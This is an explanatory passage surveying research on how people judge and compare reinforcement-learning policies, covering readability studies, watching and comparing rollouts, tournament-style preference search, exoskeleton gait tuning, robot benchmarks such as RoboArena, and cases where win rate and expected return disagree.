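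A reader who knows what a policy does in most states may still misjudge how well it performs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) trained simple models to imitate a neural network that controlled a lunar lander. A decision tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, and a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the state's features for each action, did so in 73%. But the tree earned 46% of the network's return, while the regression earned 198%. The network itself performed poorly, so some departures from it evidently helped. The percentage of matching actions doesn't show which departures helped, and a wrong action just above the ground matters much more than one high up.

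### Can people tell what a set of rules allows?

All of this suggests that reading a policy should be hard, but people might have good shortcuts. The most direct test of this comes from outside preference-based reinforcement learning. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) studied *signal temporal logic*, a notation for what must be true of a robot's movements and when. For the tea robot, a specification could require that the cup tilts by less than ten degrees throughout the first forty seconds, and that the robot reaches the armchair within that time.

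Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, 13 of whom rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Participants learned the rules of a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and practised reading specifications. Each then judged 30 cases. Each case gave a starting position and a specification for the blue team's plans, written as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. They could call the specification valid, invalid because no plan could meet it, or invalid because some permitted plan would lose. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

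Participants got 45% of the answers right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing randomly among the three answers would give 33%, and always answering "valid" would give about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

The participants leaned towards answering "valid". They were right more often than not when the specification was valid, but wrong more often than not when it permitted a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan without considering what else the specification allowed.

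People's confidence was almost useless for telling when they were wrong. They were more confident when they were right, but only by a negligible amount, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Those familiar with formal methods scored somewhat better overall, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

Participants preferred the English text, but the three formats made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols each, and within that range neither length nor nesting significantly affected accuracy.

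These results don't transfer directly to policies. A specification leaves open which of many plans the robot will carry out, whereas a deterministic policy fixes one action in every state, so a reader has fewer possibilities to consider. Participants also had to check whether *every* permitted plan won, which is stricter than judging which of two policies does better on average. No participant watched the plans, so the experiment can't show that watching them would have worked better.

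A study by Greenman and colleagues, whose data Siu and colleagues reanalysed, provides a hint that a single sequence of events is easier to judge. Students and researchers who judged whether one sequence satisfied a formula were right more often than people who had to judge everything a specification allowed. But the students and researchers all had some training in logic and chose between two answers instead of three, which explains part of their advantage.

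### Trees, text and networks

Researchers who study readable policies usually set an easier task, which is to read a policy and predict the action it will take in a given state. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, 15 people received a decision tree, a list of rules and a small neural network, each a policy for balancing a pole on a moving cart. They predicted each policy's action in five states.

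In tests like this, trees do better than networks. In a study for *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2019), twenty university students worked out a scheduling policy's output faster and more accurately with trees than with neural networks, and rated the trees as more interpretable. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) reports a similar result for driving policies, where both a tree and a written paragraph were easier to follow than a network and took significantly less time. In a much smaller test for *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), ten people answered 144 questions about logic programs that described robots' decisions. They scored above the 50% expected from guessing and took roughly eight seconds per question, but the researchers call this a minimal experiment.

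So the form in which a designer writes a policy matters to readers. However, these tests mostly cover only the second of the four steps above. The experimenter supplies the state, and the participant applies the rule to it. She doesn't have to predict which states will come up or what will happen after the action, or judge whether the result is good.

In one study, people could work out a policy's action from its structure without knowing what the policy was about. Qian and colleagues showed 50 people states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree and asked them to infer the tree's action. The tree tests numbered features that a neural network extracted from the screen. One path checks in turn whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08, and ends at action 7. Participants could answer correctly just by comparing numbers,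 without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man was chasing a ghost or fleeing from one. Qian and colleagues plan to give the features a meaning in future work.

The method also includes a task in which people watch paired clips of the original policy and its readable imitation and rate how much they trust each. The task using the tree has a correct answer, while this one records an opinion, so the two can't show whether the tree or the clips gave people a better understanding.

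Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, show people an organised summary of what a team of agents did, rather than the policies' structure or raw recordings. They run the team, such as a group of rescue robots, and record which agents complete which tasks. From these trajectories their program draws a diagram showing which tasks were completed before others, and it can also answer questions in plain language ("task B may need to be completed"). In two user studies, these summaries helped people answer questions about the team's behaviour more accurately. Other researchers summarise a policy by selecting video clips.

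### The missing comparison

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, came closest to testing structure against behaviour. They recruited 231 people online, who each watched a one-minute video of a simulated car on a three-lane highway and then four eight-second clips. After each clip, participants chose what the car would do next from five options and stated how confident they were. In the second phase, they made the same four predictions with the car's policy in front of them, presented as either a decision tree, text generated from a template, simplified text or a program.

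The tree helped more than the texts. In a regression that controlled for demographic factors, people with the tree got about 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people with the simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree, much as those in the capture-the-flag experiment preferred text that didn't improve their accuracy. A researcher who only asked people which format they liked would choose the wrong one for this task. The tree's advantage was smaller among people with little experience of computer science, which matters for a method meant for ordinary labellers.

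Some people couldn't use the policy. One called the program "functionally useless", and another, who had received the detailed text, preferred to go by first impressions from the video.

This design can show which format is the best addition to a video, but not whether structure works better than video, because nobody received the structure alone. Everyone also answered the same questions twice, first without the policy and then with it, so any improvement in the second phase could partly come from practice.

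A limited search found no experiment in which the same people judged the same policies once from their structure and once from their trajectories. Such an experiment would need pairs of policies that are short enough to read and have known expected returns. Participants would say which policy in each pair is better, with equal time for reading and for watching. The outcome might well depend on the policies. Readers could do better with a three-leaf tree in a familiar setting, and watchers with a large tree whose effects depend on how a rug behaves.

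### Measuring readability without readers

One reason for the gap is that user studies are hard to run. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) point out that these studies require time, a varied group of participants and ethical review, and that results from one group and application may not hold for another. They wanted to compare roughly 40,000 policies, far too many for human readers, so they used two proxies. The time a computer needs to choose an action stands for the effort of working through one decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

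A person who follows a decision tree to a single action reads only one branch, so a huge tree can be quick to use but impractical to read in full. Kohler and colleagues cite the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton's argument that a compact neural network may be easier to read than a very deep tree.

Before anything is measured, every policy is rewritten as a plain sequence of arithmetic and comparisons. Otherwise a large network and a small one could both look like a single line of code that calls a library. With this step, the proxies agree with some findings from older user studies, such as that trees of different sizes differ in readability, so they are reasonable for ranking policies by complexity. But a computer takes as long to answer "is the cat closer than one metre?" as "is feature 13 below 0.81?", even though the first question is far more useful to the robot's owner.

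Ringer and Tokic count leaves instead, but acknowledge that a larger tree can be easier to understand than a smaller one if its questions are clearer. They call for user studies to find out which measures match human understanding. In wider research on explaining AI models, some groups use a language model instead of a person to predict the output from the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can predict the output without using the explanation, in which case its correct predictions would be little evidence of how useful the explanation is to a person.

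Siu and colleagues found the same gap in the related literature on temporal logic. Of 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic specifications, none had tested the claim on anyone except the paper's own authors.

### When reading works better than watching

The best argument for looking at structure is that a person watching behaviour can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the tea robot fails on one trip in a hundred, when the cat sits directly in its path. The chance that ten recorded trips contain no failure is $0.99^{10}$, or 90%. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a person would have to watch 299 forty-second trips, which takes more than three hours. If the robot fails once in a thousand trips, reaching the same 95% chance takes 33 hours. But if the policy includes the rule "cat on the left, steer right; cat on the right, steer left", a reader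 may notice within seconds that it has no instruction for a cat in the middle.

A few rollouts can also give people the wrong impression of a policy. Tambwekar and Gombolay made two versions of their opening video, both showing the same policy driving a car. In one the car reached the finish line, and in the other it crashed. People who saw it succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the car, but which video they saw made no difference to how well they later predicted its actions.

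Programs can also analyse a policy's structure. Kohler and colleagues mention *formal verification*, in which a program checks whether a policy can ever violate a stated requirement. This check covers situations that do not appear in any recording, and it doesn't depend on how well people can read the policy. But somebody must first state the requirement, which is difficult for the same tasks in which designers struggle to write a reward.

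The decision tree that people read is often only an imitation of the network that controls the robot. Qian and colleagues train their tree on states that the network visited during rollouts, so they have no data on how the two compare in situations that never came up, which are the ones where reading was supposed to be better than watching. Running the robot on the tree itself removes this problem but can reduce performance. When Ringer and Tokic converted the network of a simulated two-legged walker into a tree with up to 1,024 leaves, its average return fell from 3,917 to 1,815. On some simpler tasks, the tree did about as well as the network.

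The second complication is that people tend to accept a specification as valid, as Siu and colleagues found. Their participants did worst on the specifications that allowed a loss, so people may not notice that the instruction about the cat is missing. Siu and colleagues propose some remedies but have not yet tested them. One is to show several specifications and ask which is valid, so that a person inclined to say yes still has to choose. Another is to show each specification with examples of the behaviour it produces.

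## How can people compare two policies by watching them?

A person who watches one rollout of each policy learns which did better in those rollouts. Judging the policies themselves requires combining many such comparisons or carefully choosing which moments the person sees. The methods described so far mostly combine the comparisons by learning a reward from them. Wirth and colleagues distinguish these from methods that learn a policy from preferences without estimating rewards. Two examples from the early 2010s show how such methods work and how many comparisons they can require.

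### Guessing which policy the labeller has in mind

Wilson and colleagues' method of 2012 assumes that the labeller has an ideal policy in mind, with parameters $\theta$ that the algorithm doesn't know. The algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the policies it can represent, and updates it like this:

1. *Draw candidates.* It draws a sample of policies from the current distribution, so likely policies come up more often.
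2. *Choose a query.* It picks a starting state and two short trajectories that begin there.
3. *Ask* the labeller which trajectory she prefers.
4. *Update the distribution.* Policies that would have behaved more like the preferred trajectory become more probable, and the others less.
5. *Repeat*, and at the end return the most probable policy.

The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{answers}) \;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_i \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\tau_i^-,\tau_\theta)-d(\tau_i^+,\tau_\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

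$\tau_i^+$ is the trajectory she preferred in query $i$, $\tau_i^-$ is the one she rejected, and $\tau_\theta$ is the trajectory policy $\theta$ would have produced from the same start. The function $d$ measures how different two trajectories are, and $\sigma$ describes how noisy her answers are. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals ½ when $\tau_\theta$ is equally far from both trajectories.

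Suppose the tea robot has only three possible policies: always drive round the rug, always drive over it, or drive over it only if the cup is at most half full. Each starts with a probability of one third. The first query begins with a full cup, and the labeller prefers the trip round the rug. If her answers match her ideal policy 90% of the time, "always over" drops to 5% and the other two rise to 47% each. Another query with a full cup couldn't separate those two, because both would go round. So the second query begins with a nearly empty cup, and she prefers the trip over the rug. The conditional policy now has a probability of 82%, and the other two have 9% each.

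Wilson and colleagues tried two ways of finding such queries. One draws two policies from the distribution and looks for a starting state from which they behave differently. The other estimates how much each possible answer would change the distribution and picks the query with the largest expected change. In four simulated control tasks with scripted answers, both did better than choosing queries at random.

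Every answer changes the probability of every policy, including policies that nobody has watched. Learning about unwatched policies this way depends on the assumption that the labeller prefers whichever trajectory looks more like her ideal. A trip that follows the ideal route exactly but tips the cup over in the last second may be closer to $\tau_\theta$, by most measures of distance, than a trip that takes another route and keeps the cup upright. She would choose the trip with the upright cup, and the algorithm would make the wrong inference about the route. According to Wirth and colleagues, the method also requires each trajectory to be described by features, so the designer has to decide in advance which differences between trajectories matter.

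### A tournament between policies

Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues took a different approach in *Preference-Based Evolutionary Direct Policy Search* (2013) and in a longer journal paper the following year. They don't assume an ideal policy or a measure of distance. Their algorithm holds tournaments among candidate policies and uses the results to generate better candidates:

1. *Generate candidates.* The algorithm draws a set of policies, say ten, from a distribution over policy parameters.
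2. *Compare rollouts.* It runs two candidates and obtains a preference between the two trajectories. A win counts 1, a loss 0, and a tie or an incomparable pair ½.
3. *Estimate the win rate* for each pair of candidates, with a margin of error.
4. *Drop the losers.* Once the margins show that a candidate can't be among the best few, the algorithm stops comparing it. A candidate that is certain of its place also needs no more comparisons.
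5. *Breed.* It shifts the distribution towards the winners' parameters and draws the next generation.

The second paper also covers cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. No candidate is then the best, so the algorithm looks for the smallest group whose members all beat every candidate outside it.

The margin in step 3 comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*. If $p$ is the true win rate and $\hat p$ the share of wins in $n$ independent comparisons, then

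$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons are enough to keep the error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. To tell a win rate of 60% from an even 50% with 95% confidence, set $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$. The result is 185 comparisons. Ten policies form 45 pairs, so comparing them all this thoroughly takes 8,325 comparisons. If each comparison shows two forty-second trips by the tea robot, the labeller will be watching for 185 hours.

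Even this is optimistic, because a 5% chance of error in each pair means about two of the 45 verdicts could be wrong. An algorithm that drops losers early also has to check the results repeatedly, and each check is another chance for luck to produce a wrong verdict. The table shows how many comparisons a verdict takes if the observed share of wins equals the true win rate. The last column divides the 5% risk among all 45 pairs and up to 1,000 checks of each.

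| Win rate of the better policy | One pair, checked once | One of 45 pairs, checked after every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 185 | 721 |
| 70% | 47 | 181 |
| 80% | 21 | 81 |
| 90% | 12 | 46 |

Early elimination saves many comparisons when some candidates are hopeless, since 46 comparisons are enough to establish a 90% win rate. The savings are small when all the candidates are similar, which is likely late in the search because the survivors' descendants resemble one another. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it holds for any bounded result. The usual normal approximation would need only about half as many comparisons for a single check of one pair.

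The algorithm can't use these answers to judge the next generation. If A beat B in 60% of comparisons, that result can't be used to rate a new policy C, which has been compared with neither, because the answers don't record why A won. A learned reward can score any trajectory, including C's, without new answers, though it may score them wrongly. The tournament avoids that kind of error but has to start again with every generation. It also counts only how often a policy wins and not by how much, so the policy it ranks first need not have the highest expected return.

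### Comparing gaits by walking in them

With some machines, people can compare policies by feel. A lower-body exoskeleton, for example, is a motorised frame that moves the wearer's legs. Its gait depends on settings such as step length and duration, and each combination of settings amounts to a policy. The wearer can feel whether a gait is comfortable or throws her off balance, but an observer would miss much of this.

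In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2020) had people walk in one gait, then in another, and say which they preferred. The wearer could also suggest an improvement, such as longer steps. Their algorithm, CoSpar, estimates how much the wearer would like each combination of settings and how uncertain each estimate is. To choose the next gait, it draws one plausible set of scores from these estimates and picks the gait that scores highest. It therefore often picks gaits that the wearer probably likes, as well as some that she hasn't tried but might like.

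CoSpar assumes that similar settings feel similar, so an answer about a 16-centimetre step also provides information about steps of 15 and 17 centimetres. The tournament's answers can't be reused this way. Each new gait can also be compared with the previous one, so the wearer only has to walk in one new gait for each answer.

In trials on a real exoskeleton, the algorithm consistently found settings that the wearers preferred. A follow-up from the same year extended the method to six settings, including pelvic tilt, by searching along one line through the space of settings at a time. Wearers' preferences corresponded to some extent with measures of how dynamic a gait was, but also differed from person to person. In *ROIAL* (2021), Li, Tucker and colleagues tried to map three wearers' preferences across many gaits instead of finding each wearer's favourite. Their algorithm avoided gaits that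 a wearer was likely to find unpleasant or unsafe, a restriction that matters much more when people wear the exoskeleton than when they watch a video.

In *User Preference Optimization for Control of Ankle Exoskeletons Using Sample Efficient Active Learning* (Lee, Shetty and colleagues, 2023), wearers of a lighter device that assists only the ankle repeatedly chose between two versions of its controller, which had four adjustable parameters. Their preferences settled after 43 comparisons on average, and they then chose the resulting settings over random ones 88% of the time. The researchers had already trained the program on earlier users' preferences, which gave it a head start.

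Forty-three comparisons is far fewer than 8,325, but the two tasks differ. The exoskeleton studies search for one good gait among settings that vary smoothly, and don't aim to guarantee the right answer for every pair. The wearer also takes dozens of steps in a minute of walking, so she repeats the same short movement many times before she answers, while someone who watches a single tea delivery sees the task done once. But a minute on a flat floor doesn't show how the gait would handle stairs or a stumble.

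### Showing the moments where two agents disagree

Most people who choose between two robots or two self-driving cars will have time to watch a few clips at most, so researchers have looked for ways to pick clips that give a good idea of a whole policy. HIGHLIGHTS, a method from 2018, shows the moments in which the agent's choice matters most. It finds them using *Q-values*, the agent's estimates of the return it will get after each possible action. A moment counts as important if the best action has a much higher Q-value than the second best.

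The method makes a separate video for each agent, which can make two agents hard to compare. If the same moments count as important for both agents and both act the same way in them, the videos look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere. If the videos show different situations, the viewer can't tell what each agent would have done in the other's situations. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, proposed showing people the moments in which two agents would act differently.

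The DISAGREEMENTS program runs one agent, the Leader, and checks at every step which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would take. When the two choose different actions, the program saves the situation and lets the Disagreer take over for a few steps (five in the first experiment). It then returns to the saved situation and continues with the Leader until the next disagreement. Afterwards the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

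This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial. One car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and a few seconds later both are in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by where it leads:

$$\text{importance} = \bigl|V(s_L)-V(s_D)\bigr|, \qquad V(s)=V_L(s)+V_D(s)$$

$s_L$ and $s_D$ are the states the two agents have reached after the few steps, and $V_L$ and $V_D$ are the agents' valuations of a state, rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the agents value the Leader's final state at 0.8 and 0.7, and the Disagreer's at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance is then (0.8 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.8. The program picks the five highest-ranking disagreements that don't overlap too much and shows both agents' paths on the same screen.

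Amitai and Amir tested the clips with 74 people recruited online. The agents played Frogger, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. One agent averaged about 110,000 points. A second, which saw oncoming cars less well, averaged about 55,000, and a third, with half the training, averaged about 50,000. To compare the two methods, the study showed each participant only HIGHLIGHTS videos or only DISAGREEMENTS videos. For each of the three pairs of agents, participants chose the better player and earned ten cents if they were right. They could pause and replay the videos as often as they liked.

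People who saw the separate highlight videos were poor at picking the better agent, even when it scored twice as many points as the other. Several described the best agent as indecisive, apparently because of one clip in which its frog hopped back and forth between logs. People who saw the disagreement clips did significantly better on all three pairs, but they were no more confident and no more satisfied with the videos.

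The disagreement clips showed different moments from the highlights, and they also showed both agents together instead of in two separate videos. Some of the improvement may therefore come from seeing the agents side by side. A third group that watched both agents respond to the same randomly chosen situations could have separated the two effects.

A second experiment, with 45 people, had more mixed results. The agents drove on a motorway and had different priorities, such as speed or distance from other cars. Participants judged which agent showed a given trait more strongly. DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on one pair of agents, mostly because the highlights of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane, and driving in that lane was a trait of the other agent. On one question about another pair, DISAGREEMENTS did worse because its clips showed the agent whose priority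 was distance from other cars when it was in an empty lane and could drive fast.

The ranking formula may also be less suitable for agents with different priorities. Suppose each agent values its own final state at 0.8 and the other's at 0.3. Both states then total 1.1, so the clip's importance is zero and the program ranks it last, although a buyer choosing between a fast car and a cautious one would presumably want to see it. Because the formula uses only the agents' valuations, it also cannot find a danger that neither agent has learned to recognise.

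Selected clips also don't show how often the agents disagree. For example, if two versions of the tea robot differ only when the cat is on the rug, all five clips would show a striking difference, even if the cat is there only once a year. The clips help people recognise a difference, but a win rate requires rollouts that weren't selected to show one.

### Summaries in words

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaced the clips with text. The program records 50 episodes of an agent in a small grid world, turns every observation and action into a short description, and has a language model summarise the agent's habits. One such habit might be following the wall on its right. The summary can be based on far more behaviour than most people would watch.

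The researchers compared these text summaries with HIGHLIGHTS videos in a study with 192 people. Participants watched two minutes of an agent trying to unlock a door, then rated both kinds of summary. They rated the text higher on every measure, and 75.5% thought it was better for understanding the agent. One participant praised the text as objective and said that with the video she had to rely on her own interpretation.

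In a second task, participants saw one kind of summary and had to identify which of three short videos showed the agent it described. The text did not significantly change how often they were right, although it made them more confident about one of the three agents. As with the policy formats in the previous section, the format people preferred was not clearly more useful to them. The three agents also had very different success rates, unlocking the door in 93%, 77% and 0% of episodes. Admoni and colleagues didn't ask which agent was better, so the study doesn't show whether text helps people choose.

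A language model's summary can also describe habits that the agent doesn't have. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos and found an average precision of 82%, counting partial matches as half. But every student who reviewed one particular agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls". A participant who regards the text as objective would have no reason to doubt such a claim.

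### RoboArena

Since 2025, researchers have used paired comparisons on a large scale to rank robot policies that others have already trained. These policies, called *generalists*, take an instruction in ordinary language ("put the cup on the plate") and control a robot arm in rooms that were not in their training data. Researchers traditionally rank them by running each on the same fixed list of tasks, but exactly the same scene, lighting and camera angle are hard to recreate in different laboratories. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) requires the conditions to match only within each pair.

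A central server randomly assigns two policies to an evaluator at one of seven universities. She sees only two server addresses, so she doesn't know which policies she is testing. She arranges a scene, makes up a task and runs one policy, then restores the scene as closely as she can and runs the other. She gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, states which she prefers, and explains why in writing. She decides for herself what makes one policy better. She earns a credit for each comparison, which she can use to have her own policies tested.

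The first round compared seven policies in 612 pairs. That makes about 29 comparisons for each of the 21 possible pairings, which by Hoeffding's inequality leaves a margin of error of 25 percentage points either way. Few pairings had enough data to settle them on their own. A statistical model makes the ranking possible by pooling the results from all pairings. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the model ranks A above C, even with few direct comparisons between them.

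The standard choice would be the Bradley-Terry model with one ability score per policy. Atreya and colleagues extended it because the evaluators' tasks vary so much. If a task is very easy, both policies succeed, and the comparison reveals little. Their model sorts the comparisons into $T$ groups and gives the probability that A wins as

$$P(A \succ B)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nu_t\;\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr]$$

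In this formula, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\theta$ is a policy's general ability, $\tau_t$ is the difficulty of group $t$, and $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in that group. The offset $\psi$ lets a policy be unusually good or bad at one kind of task. Each term is the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. Suppose A has ability 1 and B has ability 0, with no offsets. On a task of difficulty 0.5, A alone succeeds 39% of the time and B alone 14%. On a task of difficulty −3, these figures fall to 5% and 2%, because both usually succeed.

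The program has to infer which group each comparison belongs to, so it alternates between estimating the groups from the current scores and improving the scores given those groups. With the default of 60 groups and seven policies, the model has more than 500 parameters for 612 answers. A penalty on large abilities and offsets keeps it from fitting every upset as a special case.

To check the ranking, the evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task and scored their progress, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. Atreya and colleagues treated the average scores from all these rollouts as the correct answer. Rankings from paired preferences matched it more closely than rankings from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy, and the paper's extended model matched it more closely than plain Bradley-Terry. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

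However, this test favored the paired comparisons, because the "correct" ranking came from the same evaluators, scenes and tasks as the preferences, while the conventional test used other tasks. The result supports testing generalist policies on varied tasks, but it is weaker evidence that preferences are better than scores. Averaging the progress scores from the paired runs also gave a ranking close to the correct one.

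Preferences and progress scores conflicted in 11% of the comparisons. In some of these the evaluator preferred the policy with the lower score. In others she gave both policies the same score but still had a preference, for instance because one robot moved more quickly or confidently. Atreya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both measures.

### RobotArena ∞

Paired tests with real robots still need someone to reset the scene after every run. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) moved the runs into simulation, so people only had to watch and compare. It built the simulated scenes automatically from videos of real robots. Six policies attempted the same tasks from the same starting positions, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, compared the recordings side by side.

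Workers first had to pass a quiz by judging at least eight of ten easy pairs correctly. For each pair after that, they briefly described what each robot had done before choosing the better one or calling a tie. Jangir and colleagues report that making people write something led to more accurate answers, but they don't give the size of the effect, which would be useful to know because writing two descriptions probably takes longer than choosing a video. The evaluators in RoboArena also had to explain their preferences, and a language model used the explanations to write a report on each policy's strengths and weaknesses. Nobody tested whether having to explain their preferences changed the evaluators' answers.

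The workers made 8,749 comparisons in 70 simulated scenes, or about 580 for each of the 15 pairs of policies. If these were all independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give each pair a margin of error under six percentage points. But they aren't, because 15 pairs in 70 scenes make only 1,050 combinations, and people judged each one about eight times on average. Having several people judge the same recording gives a more precise measure of what people think of that run, but it doesn't help determine whether the robot was lucky.

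Jangir and colleagues ranked the policies with the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, excluding ties. Leaving out ties preserves the policies' order but can exaggerate the differences between them. For example, if A wins 24 of 100 comparisons, B wins 16 and 60 are ties, A's win rate without the ties is 60%, even though viewers saw no difference in most comparisons.

The resulting order exactly matched that of a *vision-language model*, an AI model that takes images as well as text. The model had scored each robot's progress from the video frames and data about the objects' positions. Six policies can be ordered in 720 ways, so an exact match is unlikely to be luck. But the match covers only simulated runs, and the robots might behave differently in a real kitchen. The researchers compared simulation with reality for three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded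 in both settings and the third failed in both.

*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used eight vision-language models instead of people to describe and then compare videos of simulated robots. There were up to 2,000 comparisons per pair of policies, which would have been far too many for human viewers. In a sample of 200 pairs of videos from a simulation matched to the team's real robot, the models chose the same video as the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time on average, compared with 83% in a standard simulated benchmark. Swapping the order of the two videos changed the models' choice in 8.5% of cases, mostly when the two were nearly equal, so Wang and colleagues randomised the order.

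## Does preferring a policy's trajectories mean preferring the policy?

An algorithm can compare two policies by counting how often each one's trajectories win in paired comparisons. It can also use the same comparisons to estimate how good each policy's trajectories are and average the estimates, as methods with a learned reward do. The two methods can favour different policies even if the labeller never makes a mistake.

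As a formula, the win rate of policy A against policy B is

$$W(A,B)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim A,\;\tau'\sim B}\bigl[P(\tau\succ\tau')\bigr] $$

Policy A is better than B by win rate if $W(A,B) > 1/2$, and better by expected return if $J(A) > J(B)$. The return $R(\tau)$ is now the score the labeller herself would give the trajectory $\tau$.

The tea robot in the earlier example makes a clean trip, with a return of 6, three times in four and spills, with a return of −2, once in four. Suppose a more careful robot takes ten seconds longer but never spills, so each of its trips has a return of 5. A labeller who watches one trip of each and always picks the better one will choose the fast robot in 75% of comparisons. Yet the fast robot's expected return is 4 and the careful robot's is 5. The fast robot's trip is better by 1 point when it doesn't spill and worse by 7 when it does, but the win rate doesn't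 reflect the size of these differences.

The two orderings agree in many ordinary cases, such as when neither policy's return varies between runs, when both policies' returns follow normal distributions, or when one policy is at least as likely as the other to exceed any given return. They can conflict only if at least one policy's returns are distributed asymmetrically, for example because it occasionally does far worse or far better than usual.

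### A better policy that usually loses

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024) give an example with two policies in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*. Policy B always earns 1. Policy A earns 10 with probability 0.1, and slightly less than 1 otherwise. If the lower amount is 0.9, A's expected return is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, nearly twice B's. But an error-free labeller who compares one rollout from each policy prefers B 90% of the time. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of that 90% more precise.

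Zhang and colleagues therefore propose showing the labeller a batch of $M$ rollouts of each policy and asking which batch is better on average. In the example, a single 10 is enough for A's batch to win, as long as $M$ is no more than 90. Its chance of winning is then $1-0.9^M$:

| Rollouts of each policy | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's batch wins | 10% | 19% | 34% | 52% | 90% |

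Their algorithm, BSAD, uses such batches to find the best action in every state, starting from the last step of the task and working backwards. It takes one action in $M$ rollouts and a rival action in another $M$, follows the best policy found so far for the remaining steps, and collects one preference between the two batches. Once each state has an action that has reliably beaten all its rivals, the algorithm moves back a step.

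In a simulation based on the example, with a program as the labeller, BSAD settled on the worse policy when $M$ was 2 or 4 and found the best one with larger batches. As $M$ grew, the total number of rollouts it needed first fell, because the answers became more decisive, and then rose, because each answer used more rollouts.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the best action wins more than half of its comparisons once $M$ reaches the order of $D^2/\Delta^2$, where $D$ is the largest possible return and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in expected return between the best action and any other. In the example this is $10^2/0.81^2$, or about 152, times an unspecified constant. Seven rollouts are enough in the example, but the bound is looser because it also has to cover much less favourable cases. A designer would also have to choose $M$ without knowing $\Delta$.

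### How mistakes carry information

The result changes if the labeller makes mistakes in the way the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A then wins slightly more than half of the single comparisons:

$$0.1\,\sigma(10-1)+0.9\,\sigma(0.9-1)=0.1\times 0.9999+0.9\times 0.475=0.53$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. (Zhang and colleagues print the formula with its sign reversed, which would make the better batch the less likely winner.) When A earns 0.9 and B earns 1, the labeller can hardly tell them apart and picks A 47.5% of the time. If A earns 10 instead, she almost always picks A, so how often she makes mistakes shows how strong her preference is.

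But these mistakes don't always correct the win rate. The fast tea robot would still win 0.75 × σ(1) + 0.25 × σ(−7) = 55% of its comparisons with the careful one, because a loss by 7 points counts as only one loss. In Zhang and colleagues' example, multiplying every score by 2.3 makes the labeller's mistakes rare enough that A's win rate drops below one half again.

A learned reward can still identify the better policy, because it uses the answers to score trajectories instead of counting wins. Suppose the labeller prefers the fast robot's clean trip to the careful robot's trip 73% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the clean trip's score is higher by 1. If she prefers the careful robot's trip to a spilled one 99.9% of the time, the spilled trip's score is lower by about 7. The fast robot makes a clean trip 75% of the time and spills 25% of the time, so its average score relative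 to the careful robot is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 7 = −1, which correctly ranks the careful robot higher.

Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, build an algorithm on this principle. It keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and over the ways the environment might respond. In each round it draws two candidates from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs each policy once, and asks which rollout is better. Agnihotri and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy's expected return can fall short of the best possible, which shrinks with more rounds. One comparison per pair of policies is enough only because the proof assumes Bradley-Terry answers.

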